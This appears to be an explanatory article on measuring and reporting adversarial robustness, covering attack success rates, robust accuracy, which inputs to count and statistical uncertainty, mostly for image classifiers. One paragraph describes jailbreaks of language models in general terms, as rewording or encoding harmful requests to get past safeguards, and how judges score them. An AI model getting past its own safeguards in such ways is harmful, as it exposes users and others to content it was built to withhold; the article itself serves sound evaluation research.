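# Reporting adversarial robustness experiments: which inputs to count, how many to test, and how to state the uncertainty

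## What an attack experiment measures

An adversarial robustness experiment measures how often a machine learning model fails when someone alters its inputs on purpose. The experimenter takes a set of test inputs, uses an attack algorithm to change each one within stated limits, runs the model on the altered inputs and reports a rate. Much of the vocabulary comes from work on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

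### Adversarial examples and threat models

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines an *adversarial example* as a modified test input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave once it is in use. Researchers showed by 2004 that such inputs could beat simple spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently showed how to construct them by optimisation, one of them against deep neural networks. Some attacks use physical objects. One team printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition systems, and another put black and white stickers on road signs to defeat a sign classifier.

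In most image experiments the change is much harder to see. Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its true class and $f$ for the classifier. The attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the pixel values, and it succeeds if

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses this form, which is nearly universal. Here $\epsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*, and $p$ determines how to measure the size of the change. With $p=\infty$, the most common choice, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. With $p=2$, the limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes, so an attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.

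*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) justifies a budget on the grounds that a small enough change should not alter the true class of an image, so if the classifier changes its answer, the classifier is wrong. Without a limit, the attacker could substitute a different picture. This reasoning does not apply in every domain. Someone disguising malware can rewrite as much of the program as they like, provided that it still does its damage.

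The attack above is *untargeted*, meaning that it succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A *targeted* attack is harder because it has to produce one particular wrong class, chosen beforehand. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran both kinds, drawing a wrong class at random for each image in the targeted attacks. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so at a given budget the best possible targeted attack cannot have a higher success rate than the best possible untargeted attack.

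Finding a suitable $\delta$ is a search problem. An attacker who can see inside the model computes how changing each pixel would affect the model's loss (a number that is large when the model gives the true class a low score). The attacker then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, brings the perturbation back within the budget if it exceeds it, and repeats. Projected gradient descent works this way, usually from a random starting point. The search can fail even when a successful perturbation exists.

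A *threat model* specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may do. In *VoteAlign* (2026), a paper on detecting adversarial images, the attacker wants any wrong answer from a classifier based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The attacker knows the classifier's architecture and parameters, and may change each pixel by at most 3/255 of the full brightness range. An attack with this full knowledge is called *white-box*. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues insist on a stated threat model because a claim of robustness without one is either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

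A jailbreak is an attack on a language model's safeguards. It starts from a harmful request that the model should refuse, rather than from a picture as in the image attack. The attacker rewords or encodes the request, or changes the model's settings, to get an answer. There is no true label to compare the answer with, so a *judge* (a person, a rule that looks for certain phrases, or another model) decides whether the response counts as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function that returns 1 or 0.

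### Four rates from one experiment

Suppose we test a classifier on 1,000 images, using an untargeted attack with a fixed budget. Before the attack, the classifier gets 760 images right and 240 wrong. The attack makes it misclassify 380 of those 760, and the other 380 stay correct. A paper could report any of the following from these counts.

| Rate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 760 / 1,000 | 76% |
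| Conditional success rate | 380 / 760 | 50% |
| Robust accuracy | (760 − 380) / 1,000 | 38% |
| Error under attack | (240 + 380) / 1,000 | 62% |

*Clean accuracy* involves no attack. The *conditional success rate* leaves out the 240 images that were wrong from the start and gives the share of the remainder that the attack turned. *Robust accuracy* is the share of all 1,000 images that the classifier gets right both before and after the attack. *Error under attack* is one minus robust accuracy, so it includes the 240 original mistakes along with the 380 new ones. (Because the attack turns exactly half of the 760, the number 380 appears twice, once for the images that fell and once for the images that survived. That is an accident of the example.)

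A short identity links the first three. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines the same quantities and points out that, with $N$ images and clean accuracy $A$, the initially correct group has $N \times A$ members. If the attack turns a share $S$ of that group, then $N \times A \times (1-S)$ images survive, and dividing by $N$ gives

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{conditional success rate}).$$

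In the example, accuracy under attack is 0.76 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.38. Error under attack is $(1-A) + A \times S$, or 0.24 + 0.38 = 0.62.

So any two of the three rates give the third, as long as robust accuracy is above zero. This is useful when reading published results. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much clean accuracy robust models give up, collects figures for ImageNet, a large set of photographs. Its robust models have clean accuracies between 50% and 84%, and robust accuracies between 26% and 64% against AutoAttack, a standard set of attack algorithms. The running example's 76% and 38% are within those ranges. One of the strong models has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy, so its conditional success rate is 1 − 62.12/78.80, or about 21%.

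The identity holds only if robust accuracy counts images that the model classifies correctly both before and after the attack. Dong and colleagues define accuracy under attack as the share of images classified correctly after the attack, regardless of how the model classified them before. The two definitions usually give the same result. They would differ if the experimenter also attacked the 240 misclassified images and the attack happened to push ten of them into the right class. Accuracy under the looser definition would then be 39%. A sensible attacker would leave those ten images unchanged, because the model already misclassified them.

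Many papers report an *attack success rate* (ASR), but the name can refer to different rates. *RobustBlack* (2024) uses it for a rate chosen to be independent of clean accuracy, and notes that this ASR equals one minus robust accuracy only for a model with 100% clean accuracy. In the running example, the ASR is 50% and one minus robust accuracy is 62%. Dong and colleagues use the name for two rates: their untargeted rate divides by the images the model classified correctly before the attack, and their targeted rate divides by all the images. For language models, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks experimenters to state whether success means that the model did not refuse, broke a policy, gave useful help or completed the harmful task, and whether the percentage counts single answers or requests with at least one successful answer among several attempts.

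Robust accuracy also depends on the perturbation budget and the attack. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting the share of images still classified correctly against the size of the allowed perturbation. In the running example, that curve would start at 76% with no perturbation and pass through 38% at the budget in use. The strict definition of robust accuracy counts an image only if *no* perturbation within the budget fools the model, and nobody can try them all. Because a stronger attack may exist, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) treats measured robust accuracy as an upper bound on the true value. In the example, the true robust accuracy on these images is therefore at most 38%.

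### From 1,000 images to a wider claim

These 1,000 images are a *sample* that stands for a *population*, the much larger collection of similar images that readers usually care about. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) imagines that the questions in a language model test were drawn at random from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of questions, and the same assumption works for images. The *estimand* is the quantity the experimenter wants to know, here robust accuracy in the whole population, and the 38% is an estimate of it.

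NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement of guidance on statistical models for AI evaluation, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test items from accuracy across all similar items. The uncertainty depends on which one is reported. If the classifier and the attack both give the same result every time, robust accuracy on these 1,000 images is exactly 38% and needs no error bar for sampling. An estimate of robust accuracy across all similar images does need one, because a different 1,000 images would have given a somewhat different number.

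The *standard error* is the typical size of that variation from one sample to the next. For a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ independent items, Miller gives it as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The standard error of the robust accuracy is $\sqrt{0.38 \times 0.62 / 1000}$, or about 1.5 percentage points. That of the conditional success rate is about 1.8 points, since it is measured on only 760 images.

A *confidence interval* is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The simplest version extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, which gives roughly 35% to 41% for the robust accuracy. As Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, the 95% describes how the method performs over many studies whose assumptions all hold. Reading it as a 95% chance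 that the true figure lies between 35% and 41% is one of the common mistakes they list, because the true value either is in that particular range or is not. It is also a mistake to expect 95% of repeat experiments to land inside the interval. For two independent samples of the same size, they put the chance that the first interval contains the second estimate at 83%, even under ideal conditions.

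Researchers as well as students make these mistakes. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and other professionals read statistical results. One of those studies gave 562 Dutch students and researchers six false statements about a 95% interval, and only about 2% of participants rejected all six. Later critics found fault with the questionnaire, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain, but other studies in the review also found high error rates.

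The remaining terms concern comparisons. Suppose the developers retrain the classifier to make it more robust, then test the new version on another 1,000 images from the same population. If retraining made no difference in the population but the difference between the two test results is statistically significant, the result is a *false positive*. With the conventional 5% threshold, this should happen in about one in twenty comparisons where retraining made no difference. If retraining did help but the test results don't show a significant improvement, the result is a *false negative*.

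*Power* is the probability of avoiding a false negative when the true effect has some stated size. Say that retraining raises the true robust accuracy from 38% to 42%. With two separate samples of 1,000, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points and the power is only about 45%, so the developers would more likely than not miss the improvement. For a rise from 38% to 48%, the power is above 99%. A power figure therefore means little without the effect size, and a failure to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. Greenland and colleagues calculate that when two studies look for the same real effect with 80% power each, there is a 32% chance that only one finds it, which people will then take for a contradiction.

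Nearly all of this arithmetic is uncontroversial, but researchers disagree about which inputs to count, including whether the experiment should include the 240 images that the classifier got wrong without an attack. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original must be classified correctly. Researchers also disagree about how large an effect to plan for. A sample of 1,000 images is more than enough to detect a ten-point difference but too small to detect a four-point one. Finally, they disagree about how to interpret an interval such as 35% to 41%, which accounts for chance in the selection of images but not for the possibility that an untried attack would work better.

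## The case for attacking only inputs the model gets right

In the running example, the classifier misreads 240 of the 1,000 images before anyone attacks it. Many experimenters drop such images and report the conditional success rate on the other 760. For an untargeted attack, Dong and colleagues write it as

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(C(x_i)=y_i \,\wedge\, C(A(x_i))\neq y_i\big), \qquad M=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(C(x_i)=y_i\big).$$

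Here $C$ is the classifier, $y_i$ is the true class of image $x_i$, and $A(x_i)$ is the attacked version of that image. The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The sum counts how many of the $N$ images the classifier got right before the attack and wrong afterwards. With $N = 1{,}000$, $M = 760$ and a sum of 380, the rate is $380/760 = 50\%$.

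Papers often count an altered image as an adversarial example only if the classifier got the original right. Carlini and colleagues mention in a footnote that some papers instead accept any altered image whose predicted class differs from the one predicted for the original. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* separates three definitions. In a "prediction change" example, the altered image's predicted class differs from the original's predicted class. In a "corrupted instance" it differs from the original's true class, and in an "error region" example it differs from the altered image's own true class.

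These definitions disagree about the 240 misread images. For example, a photograph of a cat that the classifier labels as a fox is a corrupted instance and in the error region before anyone alters it. It becomes a prediction-change example only when the attack changes the label, but any change counts as a success, even a correction from fox to cat. For an image that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, all three definitions agree, as long as the perturbation is too small to change what the picture shows. An experimenter who attacks only those images doesn't have to choose a definition, and readers don't have to find out which one applied.

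### Reasons for leaving the misread images out

The most direct argument is that an error the model already makes should not count as a success for the attack. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, tested a defence that replaces some randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the picture to remove the attacker's perturbation. They drew 1,000 random ImageNet images, of which ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, got 76% right, the same share as in the running example. They point out that, by the usual definition, an attack on any of the other images succeeds by default, because the attacker can simply return the original image. Such cases don't help measure the attack, which did nothing, or the defence, which had no perturbation to remove, so the researchers kept only the images that the classifier got right.

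Their tables therefore start from 100% accuracy on unaltered images. One strong attack cuts this to 4.8%, and the defence, with a majority vote over ten random runs, raises it to 98.0%. The attacker did not know about the defence, so this result is weak evidence of how the defence would hold up against an attacker who did. These percentages cover only the 760 or so images that passed the filter. As a share of all 1,000 images, 98.0% becomes 0.76 × 0.98, or about 74.5%. The 98% figure is more useful for judging how much of the attack's damage the defence undoes, but it is not the defended system's overall accuracy.

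Another argument concerns what a real attacker would do. Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, built a detector for adversarial images and tested it with images that their classifier had got right before they perturbed them. They reason that an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier knows which images it misclassifies and is unlikely to attack them. An experimenter who wants to imitate this attacker should not attack the 240 misclassified images.

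The argument works only if the attacker knows the true class, and Miller and colleagues themselves describe a case where the attacker does not. They distinguish an attacker who picks images from a labelled collection from one who intercepts somebody else's unlabelled image on its way to the classifier. If the interceptor is a program rather than a person looking at the image, it can ensure that the classifier's answer changes, but the change may correct a wrong answer. Such an attacker would alter all 1,000 images, so an experiment on 760 of them would not show the overall result.

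The paper's counts also seem inconsistent with its stated rule. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, the classifier got 89.47% of the 10,000 test images right. That leaves 8,947 images to attack, with one altered version of each, yet the paper lists 9,243, 9,491 and 9,920 successful adversarial images for its three attacks. Either the counts include some misclassified images or they refer to another set. This discrepancy doesn't undermine the argument about motives, but it is a good reason to report $M$ next to the rate.

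A defence can change a model's clean accuracy as well as its resistance to attack. In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) describe a defence that inserts small noise-removing networks at several points in a classifier. They count an altered image as adversarial only if the classifier gets the original right and the altered version wrong. They require the original to be classified correctly so that any accuracy lost to the defence does not confound the attack success rate.

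Their own results show how much this can matter. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, applying the defence at every available point lowered a small network's clean accuracy from 99.0% to 95.7%. Without the defence, a simple one-step attack made the network misclassify 17.6% of the digits it initially got right, compared with 14.5% with the defence. Per 1,000 digits, these rates give the following counts.

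| Per 1,000 digits | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the attack | 10 | 43 |
| Turned by the attack | 174 | 139 |
| Wrong in total | 184 | 182 |
| Conditional success rate | 17.6% | 14.5% |
| Error under attack | 18.4% | 18.2% |

The attack turned 35 fewer digits when the defence was in place, but the defended network misread 33 more digits before any attack. Error under attack hardly moved, so someone who looked only at that rate would conclude that the defence does nothing here. By the definition that Adam and colleagues use, the defence does reduce the effect of the attack, and its cost appears in clean accuracy, which they report separately. (Whether the defence is worth having is a different matter, and the conditional rate is a poor guide to it, since 17.6% and 14.5% refer to different sets of digits.)

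The remaining argument comes from transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds an altered image using one model and then tries it on another. If the second model misclassifies 24% of unaltered photographs, sending it unaltered photographs would already give a "transfer rate" of 24%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, consider it less meaningful to study transfer between two models that cannot classify the original correctly. They compared five ImageNet classifiers on 100 images that all five classified correctly, so any error on an altered image was new. When they built altered images with one of the five, ResNet-152, the other four classified only 11% to 19% of them correctly.

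*A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) applies the same filter to a larger test of 1,000 images that all four of its models classify correctly, on the grounds that the evaluation otherwise "seems meaningless". However, images that four or five models all get right are probably easier than average, and so probably harder to attack. The test set also depends on which models the experimenter includes, because one weak classifier removes images from the test for all the others.

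### The effect on measured distances

Some attacks have no fixed budget. They search for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier fail, and the experimenter reports its average size. Carlini and colleagues write the mean as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x'\in A_{x,y}} \mathcal{D}(x,x')\Big], \qquad A_{x,y}=\{x' : f(x')\neq y\},$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ measures the distance between two images and $A_{x,y}$ is the set of all images that the classifier does not put in class $y$. If the classifier already misreads $x$, then $x$ itself belongs to this set, and the smallest distance is zero.

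Suppose that an attack of this kind eventually succeeds on all 760 initially correct images, at a mean distance of 1.0. Adding the 240 misread images at distance zero gives

$$\frac{760\times 1.0 + 240\times 0}{1{,}000} = 0.76.$$

In general, the mean distance over all images is the clean accuracy times the mean distance over the images the model initially classifies correctly. A second model with the same mean of 1.0 on correctly classified images but a clean accuracy of 50% would have an overall mean of 0.50. It would look considerably more fragile than the first, even though the attacker needs perturbations of the same average size to fool it on the images it gets right.

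Reporting the median doesn't solve the problem. With 240 zeros among the 1,000 values, the median falls at about the 34th percentile of the 760 real distances. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* uses another summary, the smallest distance within which the attack succeeds on at least 90% of the images. If the 240 misread images counted as successes, the attack would need to succeed on only 660 of the other 760, or 87%, to reach that threshold. The case for excluding misread images is strong when the results are distances. An average that includes their zeros combines the model's error rate on unperturbed images with the size of the perturbations the other images needed, and clean accuracy already reports the error rate.

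### Targeted attacks and the denominator

For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues divide by all $N$ images instead of $M$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(C(A(x_i)) = y_i^{*}\big),$$

where $y_i^{*}$ is the class that the attacker wants. Nothing in the formula checks whether the classifier got the original right.

This is somewhat excusable, because a misclassified image counts as a targeted success without any perturbation only if the classifier's wrong answer happens to be the target. Dong and colleagues draw the target at random from all the classes except the true one, so the chance of a match is 1 in 999 for an ImageNet photograph and 1 in 9 for a CIFAR-10 picture. Among 240 misclassified ImageNet photographs, there would be about 0.24 such successes on average. The argument about automatic successes therefore has little force for targeted attacks when there are many classes.

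Comparing the two rates can mislead readers. The untargeted attack in the running example makes the model misclassify 380 of the 760 images it had classified correctly, a rate of 50%. A targeted attack might reach its target class on those same 380 images and also move all 240 already misclassified images from another wrong class to the target, for a rate of 620/1,000, or 62%. It would appear to beat the untargeted attack only because the two rates cover different images.

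*MissClick* (2026), which studies attacks on models that read a screenshot and choose where to click, applies the filter to both untargeted and targeted attacks. For one model, OS-Atlas, the untargeted test uses the 1,071 tasks on which the model clicked in the right place before any alteration. The targeted test uses 769 tasks, because each must also contain a suitable element for the attacker to aim at. The two success rates therefore cover different sets of tasks, but neither includes mistakes the model made before the attack.

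### What the conditional rate estimates

The estimand is

$$\Pr\big(f(A(x))\neq y \,\big|\, f(x)=y\big),$$

the probability that the attack makes the model fail on an input drawn at random from those it would otherwise get right. Without an attack, the failure rate on these inputs is zero by construction, so the whole of the measured rate is an effect of the attack. (This assumes that the model gives the same answer whenever it sees the same input, which language models often do not.) The attack can't cause a failure on the other inputs, because the model fails on them anyway. *SoundBreak* (2026), which alters only the audio given to models that also take in video and text, gives this as its reason for using the conditional rate: it measures "genuine attack-induced failures", and the model's existing errors don't inflate it.

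To calculate the rate, the experimenter needs each input's result before and after the attack, not just the two overall accuracies. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tried dividing the drop in accuracy by the clean accuracy. Across 36 image models and 19 attacks, this shortcut gave a success rate that was 3.09 percentage points too low on average, because the attacks had caused the models to classify some misread images correctly. In the running example, ten such images would lower the shortcut's result from 50% to (76 − 39)/76, or 48.7%. Many of the attacks, such as laying a geometric pattern over the picture, treat every image alike. An attacker who left misread images alone would not produce this gap.

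Filtering also discards data. An experimenter who wants 1,000 usable images has to start with about 1,316 if the classifier's clean accuracy is 76%.

The conditional rate is best suited to comparing attacks on one fixed model. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) use it this way. They study attacks whose budget limits the sum of all changes to an image, which lets the attacker change a few colour values drastically. They cap the change to any single value and measure how much success the attack loses. ResNet-50 classified 766 of 1,000 ImageNet photographs correctly, one photograph per class, and every attack on it in the main comparison used those 766. One attack succeeded on 89.03% of them (682 images) without a cap and on 84.99% (651 images) with a cap of 4/255 of the brightness range. The capped attack therefore kept 651/682,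 or 95.5%, of its successes. If the 234 misclassified photographs had counted as successes both times, the figure would have been 885/916, or 96.6%. Regardless of the cap's effect, this second figure would get closer to 100% the less accurate the classifier was before the attack.

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, call the same quantity the "fooling rate". They simulated an attacker who places four reflectors on or near a military vehicle to fool a classifier that recognises such vehicles in radar images. The average fooling rate was 69.1% when an optimisation algorithm chose the reflectors' positions and angles, and 7.4% with random choices. Both tests used the same classifier, so the difference shows how much the optimisation adds.

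Counting the images a model already gets wrong would not change which of two attacks on that model ranks higher. Error under attack is $(1-A) + A \times S$, where $A$ is clean accuracy and $S$ is the attack's success rate on the images the model gets right. With $A$ fixed, the attack with the higher $S$ also has the higher error. The gap between the attacks does shrink. At 76% clean accuracy, a ten-point difference in $S$ becomes a 7.6-point difference in error. The conditional rate $S$ is therefore less necessary than its defenders sometimes suggest, but it does measure the difference on the images where the attacks could make one. Between models, $A$ varies, so the ranking can change, and so can the set of images behind each rate. Another ImageNet classifier that Shirian and colleagues attacked got 800 of the same 1,000 photographs right, and its success rates describe those 800.

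## The case for counting every input

The conditional success rate covers only the images that a model classifies correctly without an attack, but people who use the model are affected by all of its answers. If a car's classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the car fails to stop whether or not someone tampered with the sign. On this view, the 240 images that the classifier in the running example misclassifies without an attack belong in the results.

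An experimenter who drops misclassified images also drops the ones that the defence caused the model to misclassify. *VanillaBench* argues that lower accuracy matters commercially because it means more misclassifications, annoyed users and perhaps lost revenue. A company might accept a two-point loss of clean accuracy in exchange for protection against attacks, but a ten-point loss could make the model useless to it. The losses are often closer to ten points. When 186 robust models were compared with ordinary ones, mostly of the same or a similar architecture, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet, under the usual limit on the change to any one pixel. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures, the gap was 17.5 points, or 14.0 if only exact matches of architecture count.

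### Robust accuracy on the leaderboards

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, describe a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy. They use the strict definition, under which no allowed perturbation may fool the classifier:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for all } \ \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon\big).$$

The sum runs over all $N$ images. The allowed perturbations include $\delta=0$, which leaves the image unchanged, so any image the classifier misclassifies without an attack counts as a failure.

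The leaderboard measures this with AutoAttack, a sequence of four attack algorithms introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). Each algorithm runs only on the images that survived the previous ones, and an image counts as a failure if any attack succeeds. Croce and Hein report robust accuracy on the whole test set, except for ImageNet, where they use 1,000 images. They caution that some of the papers whose defences they re-tested used only part of the test set, so the choice of images may explain part of the difference between the old and new figures.

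Computing robust accuracy doesn't require attacking the misclassified images, because they already count as failures. Croce and Hein, like the advocates of filtering, define an adversarial example only for an image that the classifier first gets right. With an untargeted attack, both sides would therefore attack the same 760 images in the running example and find the same 380 new failures. They disagree only about whether to divide by those 760 images or by all the images.

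The leaderboard also shows clean accuracy for every model. The top model in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, which gives a conditional success rate of 21.3%. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that use randomness, partly because such a classifier may give different outputs for the same image, and robust accuracy would then need another definition.

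### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts. They work with two classes, labelled $-1$ and $+1$, and a classifier that computes a score $f(X)$ and answers with its sign. The product $f(X)Y$ is then positive when the answer is right. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs with a score of zero, where the answer flips. They define three errors:

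$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} &= \Pr\big(f(X)Y\le 0\big),\\
\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}} &= \Pr\big(X \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of the boundary, and } f(X)Y>0\big),\\
\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} &= \Pr\big(f(X')Y\le 0 \text{ for some } X' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } X\big).
\end{aligned}$$

*Natural error* $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the error rate without an attack. *Boundary error* $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie so close to the boundary that an allowed perturbation can carry them across. Every input that fails under attack belongs to exactly one of these groups, so

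$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

If the attack found every vulnerable image in the running example, the robust error is 62%, the sum of the 24% natural error and the 38% boundary error. The conditional success rate is the boundary error divided by clean accuracy, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}/(1-\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}})$, or 38/76 = 50%.

The split shows how much of a model's error under attack comes from inputs it misclassifies even without an attack. For the CIFAR-10 leader above, natural error accounts for 6.3 of 26.3 points, or about a quarter. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leader has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.67% robust accuracy, so natural error accounts for 24.8 of 57.3 points, or 43%. Fixing that model's ordinary mistakes could improve its accuracy under attack nearly as much as making it harder to fool.

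Zhang and colleagues also construct an extreme case in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into segments of length $\epsilon$ whose true classes alternate. One classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can push any input into a neighbouring segment, so its boundary error is 100%. A second classifier labels every input positive. It is wrong half the time, but it has no decision boundary to cross, so its boundary error is zero. Its conditional success rate is therefore 0%, the best possible score, even though it ignores its input.

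Robust accuracy gives the constant classifier 50%, which is a fairer description. But it gives the perfect classifier 0%, so it also ranks the constant one first. That ranking is right for someone who expects an attack on every input and badly wrong for someone who expects none. This is a good reason to report clean accuracy next to robust accuracy.

The same thing can happen on a smaller scale. If the classifier in the running example misread 200 of the 380 vulnerable images even without an attack, its clean accuracy would fall from 76% to 56%, and the attack would turn 180 of 560 images. The conditional success rate would improve from 50% to 32%, although the classifier would do no better on any image and worse on 200. Robust accuracy would stay at 38%.

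### Two models in opposite order

Conditional success rate and robust accuracy can rank two classifiers in opposite orders, even when both are tested on the same 1,000 images with the same attack.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 900 | 600 |
| Turned by the attack | 450 | 240 |
| Right under attack | 450 | 360 |
| Conditional success rate | 50% | 40% |
| Robust accuracy | 45% | 36% |

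A gives 90 more right answers than B under attack and 300 more without an attack, so it is hard to think of a user who should choose B. Yet B is the more robust model by the conditional rate.

Since robust accuracy is clean accuracy times one minus the conditional rate, A comes out ahead in robust accuracy whenever

$$\frac{\text{clean}_A}{\text{clean}_B} > \frac{1-S_B}{1-S_A},$$

where $S$ is each model's conditional success rate. Here the left side is 0.90/0.60 = 1.5 and the right side is 0.60/0.50 = 1.2. With the same conditional rate of 40%, B would need a clean accuracy of 75% to draw level.

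Such reversals occur on real leaderboards. In 2021, the three best CIFAR-10 models that Croce and colleagues list ranked in the opposite order by conditional success rate.

| Rank by robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Conditional success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.23% | 66.56% | 27.8% |
| 2 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 27.7% |
| 3 | 88.50% | 64.58% | 27.0% |

Croce and Hein's results contain another case. One model has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, and another has 80.89% and 43.48%, but the attack succeeds on 49.5% of the images that the first model classifies correctly and only 46.2% for the second. *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automated robustness testing, lists a wider gap in its leaderboard data from March 2026. A model with 93.69% clean and 63.89% robust accuracy has a conditional rate of 31.8%, against 27.6% for a model with 87.50% and 63.38%. In all these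 cases the robust accuracies are within two points of each other, so the conditional rate reverses the ranking of models with similar robust accuracy. A nine-point reversal like that of A and B needs a much larger difference in clean accuracy than these leading models have.

The conditional rates of A and B also refer to different images. A's rate covers 900 images and B's covers 600, with at least 500 in common. Suppose that A correctly classifies all of B's 600 images, plus 300 harder ones. The attack might succeed against A on 200 of the shared 600 (33%) and 250 of the harder 300 (83%), which adds up to A's 450 failures. A would then be more robust than B on the images that both classify correctly (33% against 40%), and its conditional rate would be worse only because it also classifies harder images correctly.

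### Testing on a common set

The usual fix is to test every model on the images that all of them get right. Clean accuracy is then 100% for each model, so the conditional success rate is one minus robust accuracy, and both metrics rank the models in the same order. In the example above, the common set is B's 600 images, and A does better on it.

Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested transfer attacks this way in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*. They chose 5,000 ImageNet photographs at random from those that all seven of their source models, the ones used to build the altered images, classified correctly. They then tested the altered images on 18 models, including those seven. The filter did not check the other 11 models, which may have misclassified some of the original photographs, so it is only a partial fix for them.

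A common set, even when the experimenter applies it to every model, leaves out the 300 extra images that A classifies correctly, although these are much of the reason to prefer A. One weak model can also shrink the set for every other model, as in the transfer tests described earlier.

In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) show how many images a study can leave out by keeping only those that every model classifies correctly. They used seven ImageNet classifiers: five convolutional networks, from the old and fairly weak AlexNet to DenseNet-121, and two vision transformers, ViT-B and the larger ViT-L. Only 19,025 of the 50,000 validation images (38%) were classified correctly by all seven. Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that this filter removes images that are hard for at least one model and call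 the result a "best-case analysis".

They attacked each of the 19,025 images with three methods: projected gradient descent, a variant that carries momentum from step to step, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small perturbation instead of using all of a fixed perturbation budget. They created each altered image using one model and tested it on the other six. This produced 825,005 altered images that at least one other model misclassified.

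Many attack papers use about 1,000 ImageNet images, so Ozbulak and colleagues tested how much the result depends on which 1,000 are used. They drew 1,000 images at random from the 19,025, computed the transfer success rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. They report that transfer success differed by up to 12.5 percentage points between the lowest and highest draws. The average perturbation size also varied by up to 1.01 in the $p=2$ measure and 8/255 of the brightness range in the $p=\infty$ measure. They conclude that even random sampling can produce conflicting results.

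### How much of the range is ordinary sampling

A range of 12.5 points is large partly because it compares the highest and lowest of 10,000 draws. For images built on ViT-L and tested on ViT-B with projected gradient descent, the average transfer rate was 67.2%. The standard error for 1,000 independent images would be $\sqrt{0.672\times 0.328/1000}$, or 1.48 points, but it falls to about 1.45 because each draw uses up a nineteenth of a finite pool. The highest and lowest of 10,000 draws from a bell-shaped distribution lie about 7.7 standard errors apart on average, so chance alone should produce a range of about 11.1 points. The observed range was 12.3 points, from 61.7% to 74.0%.

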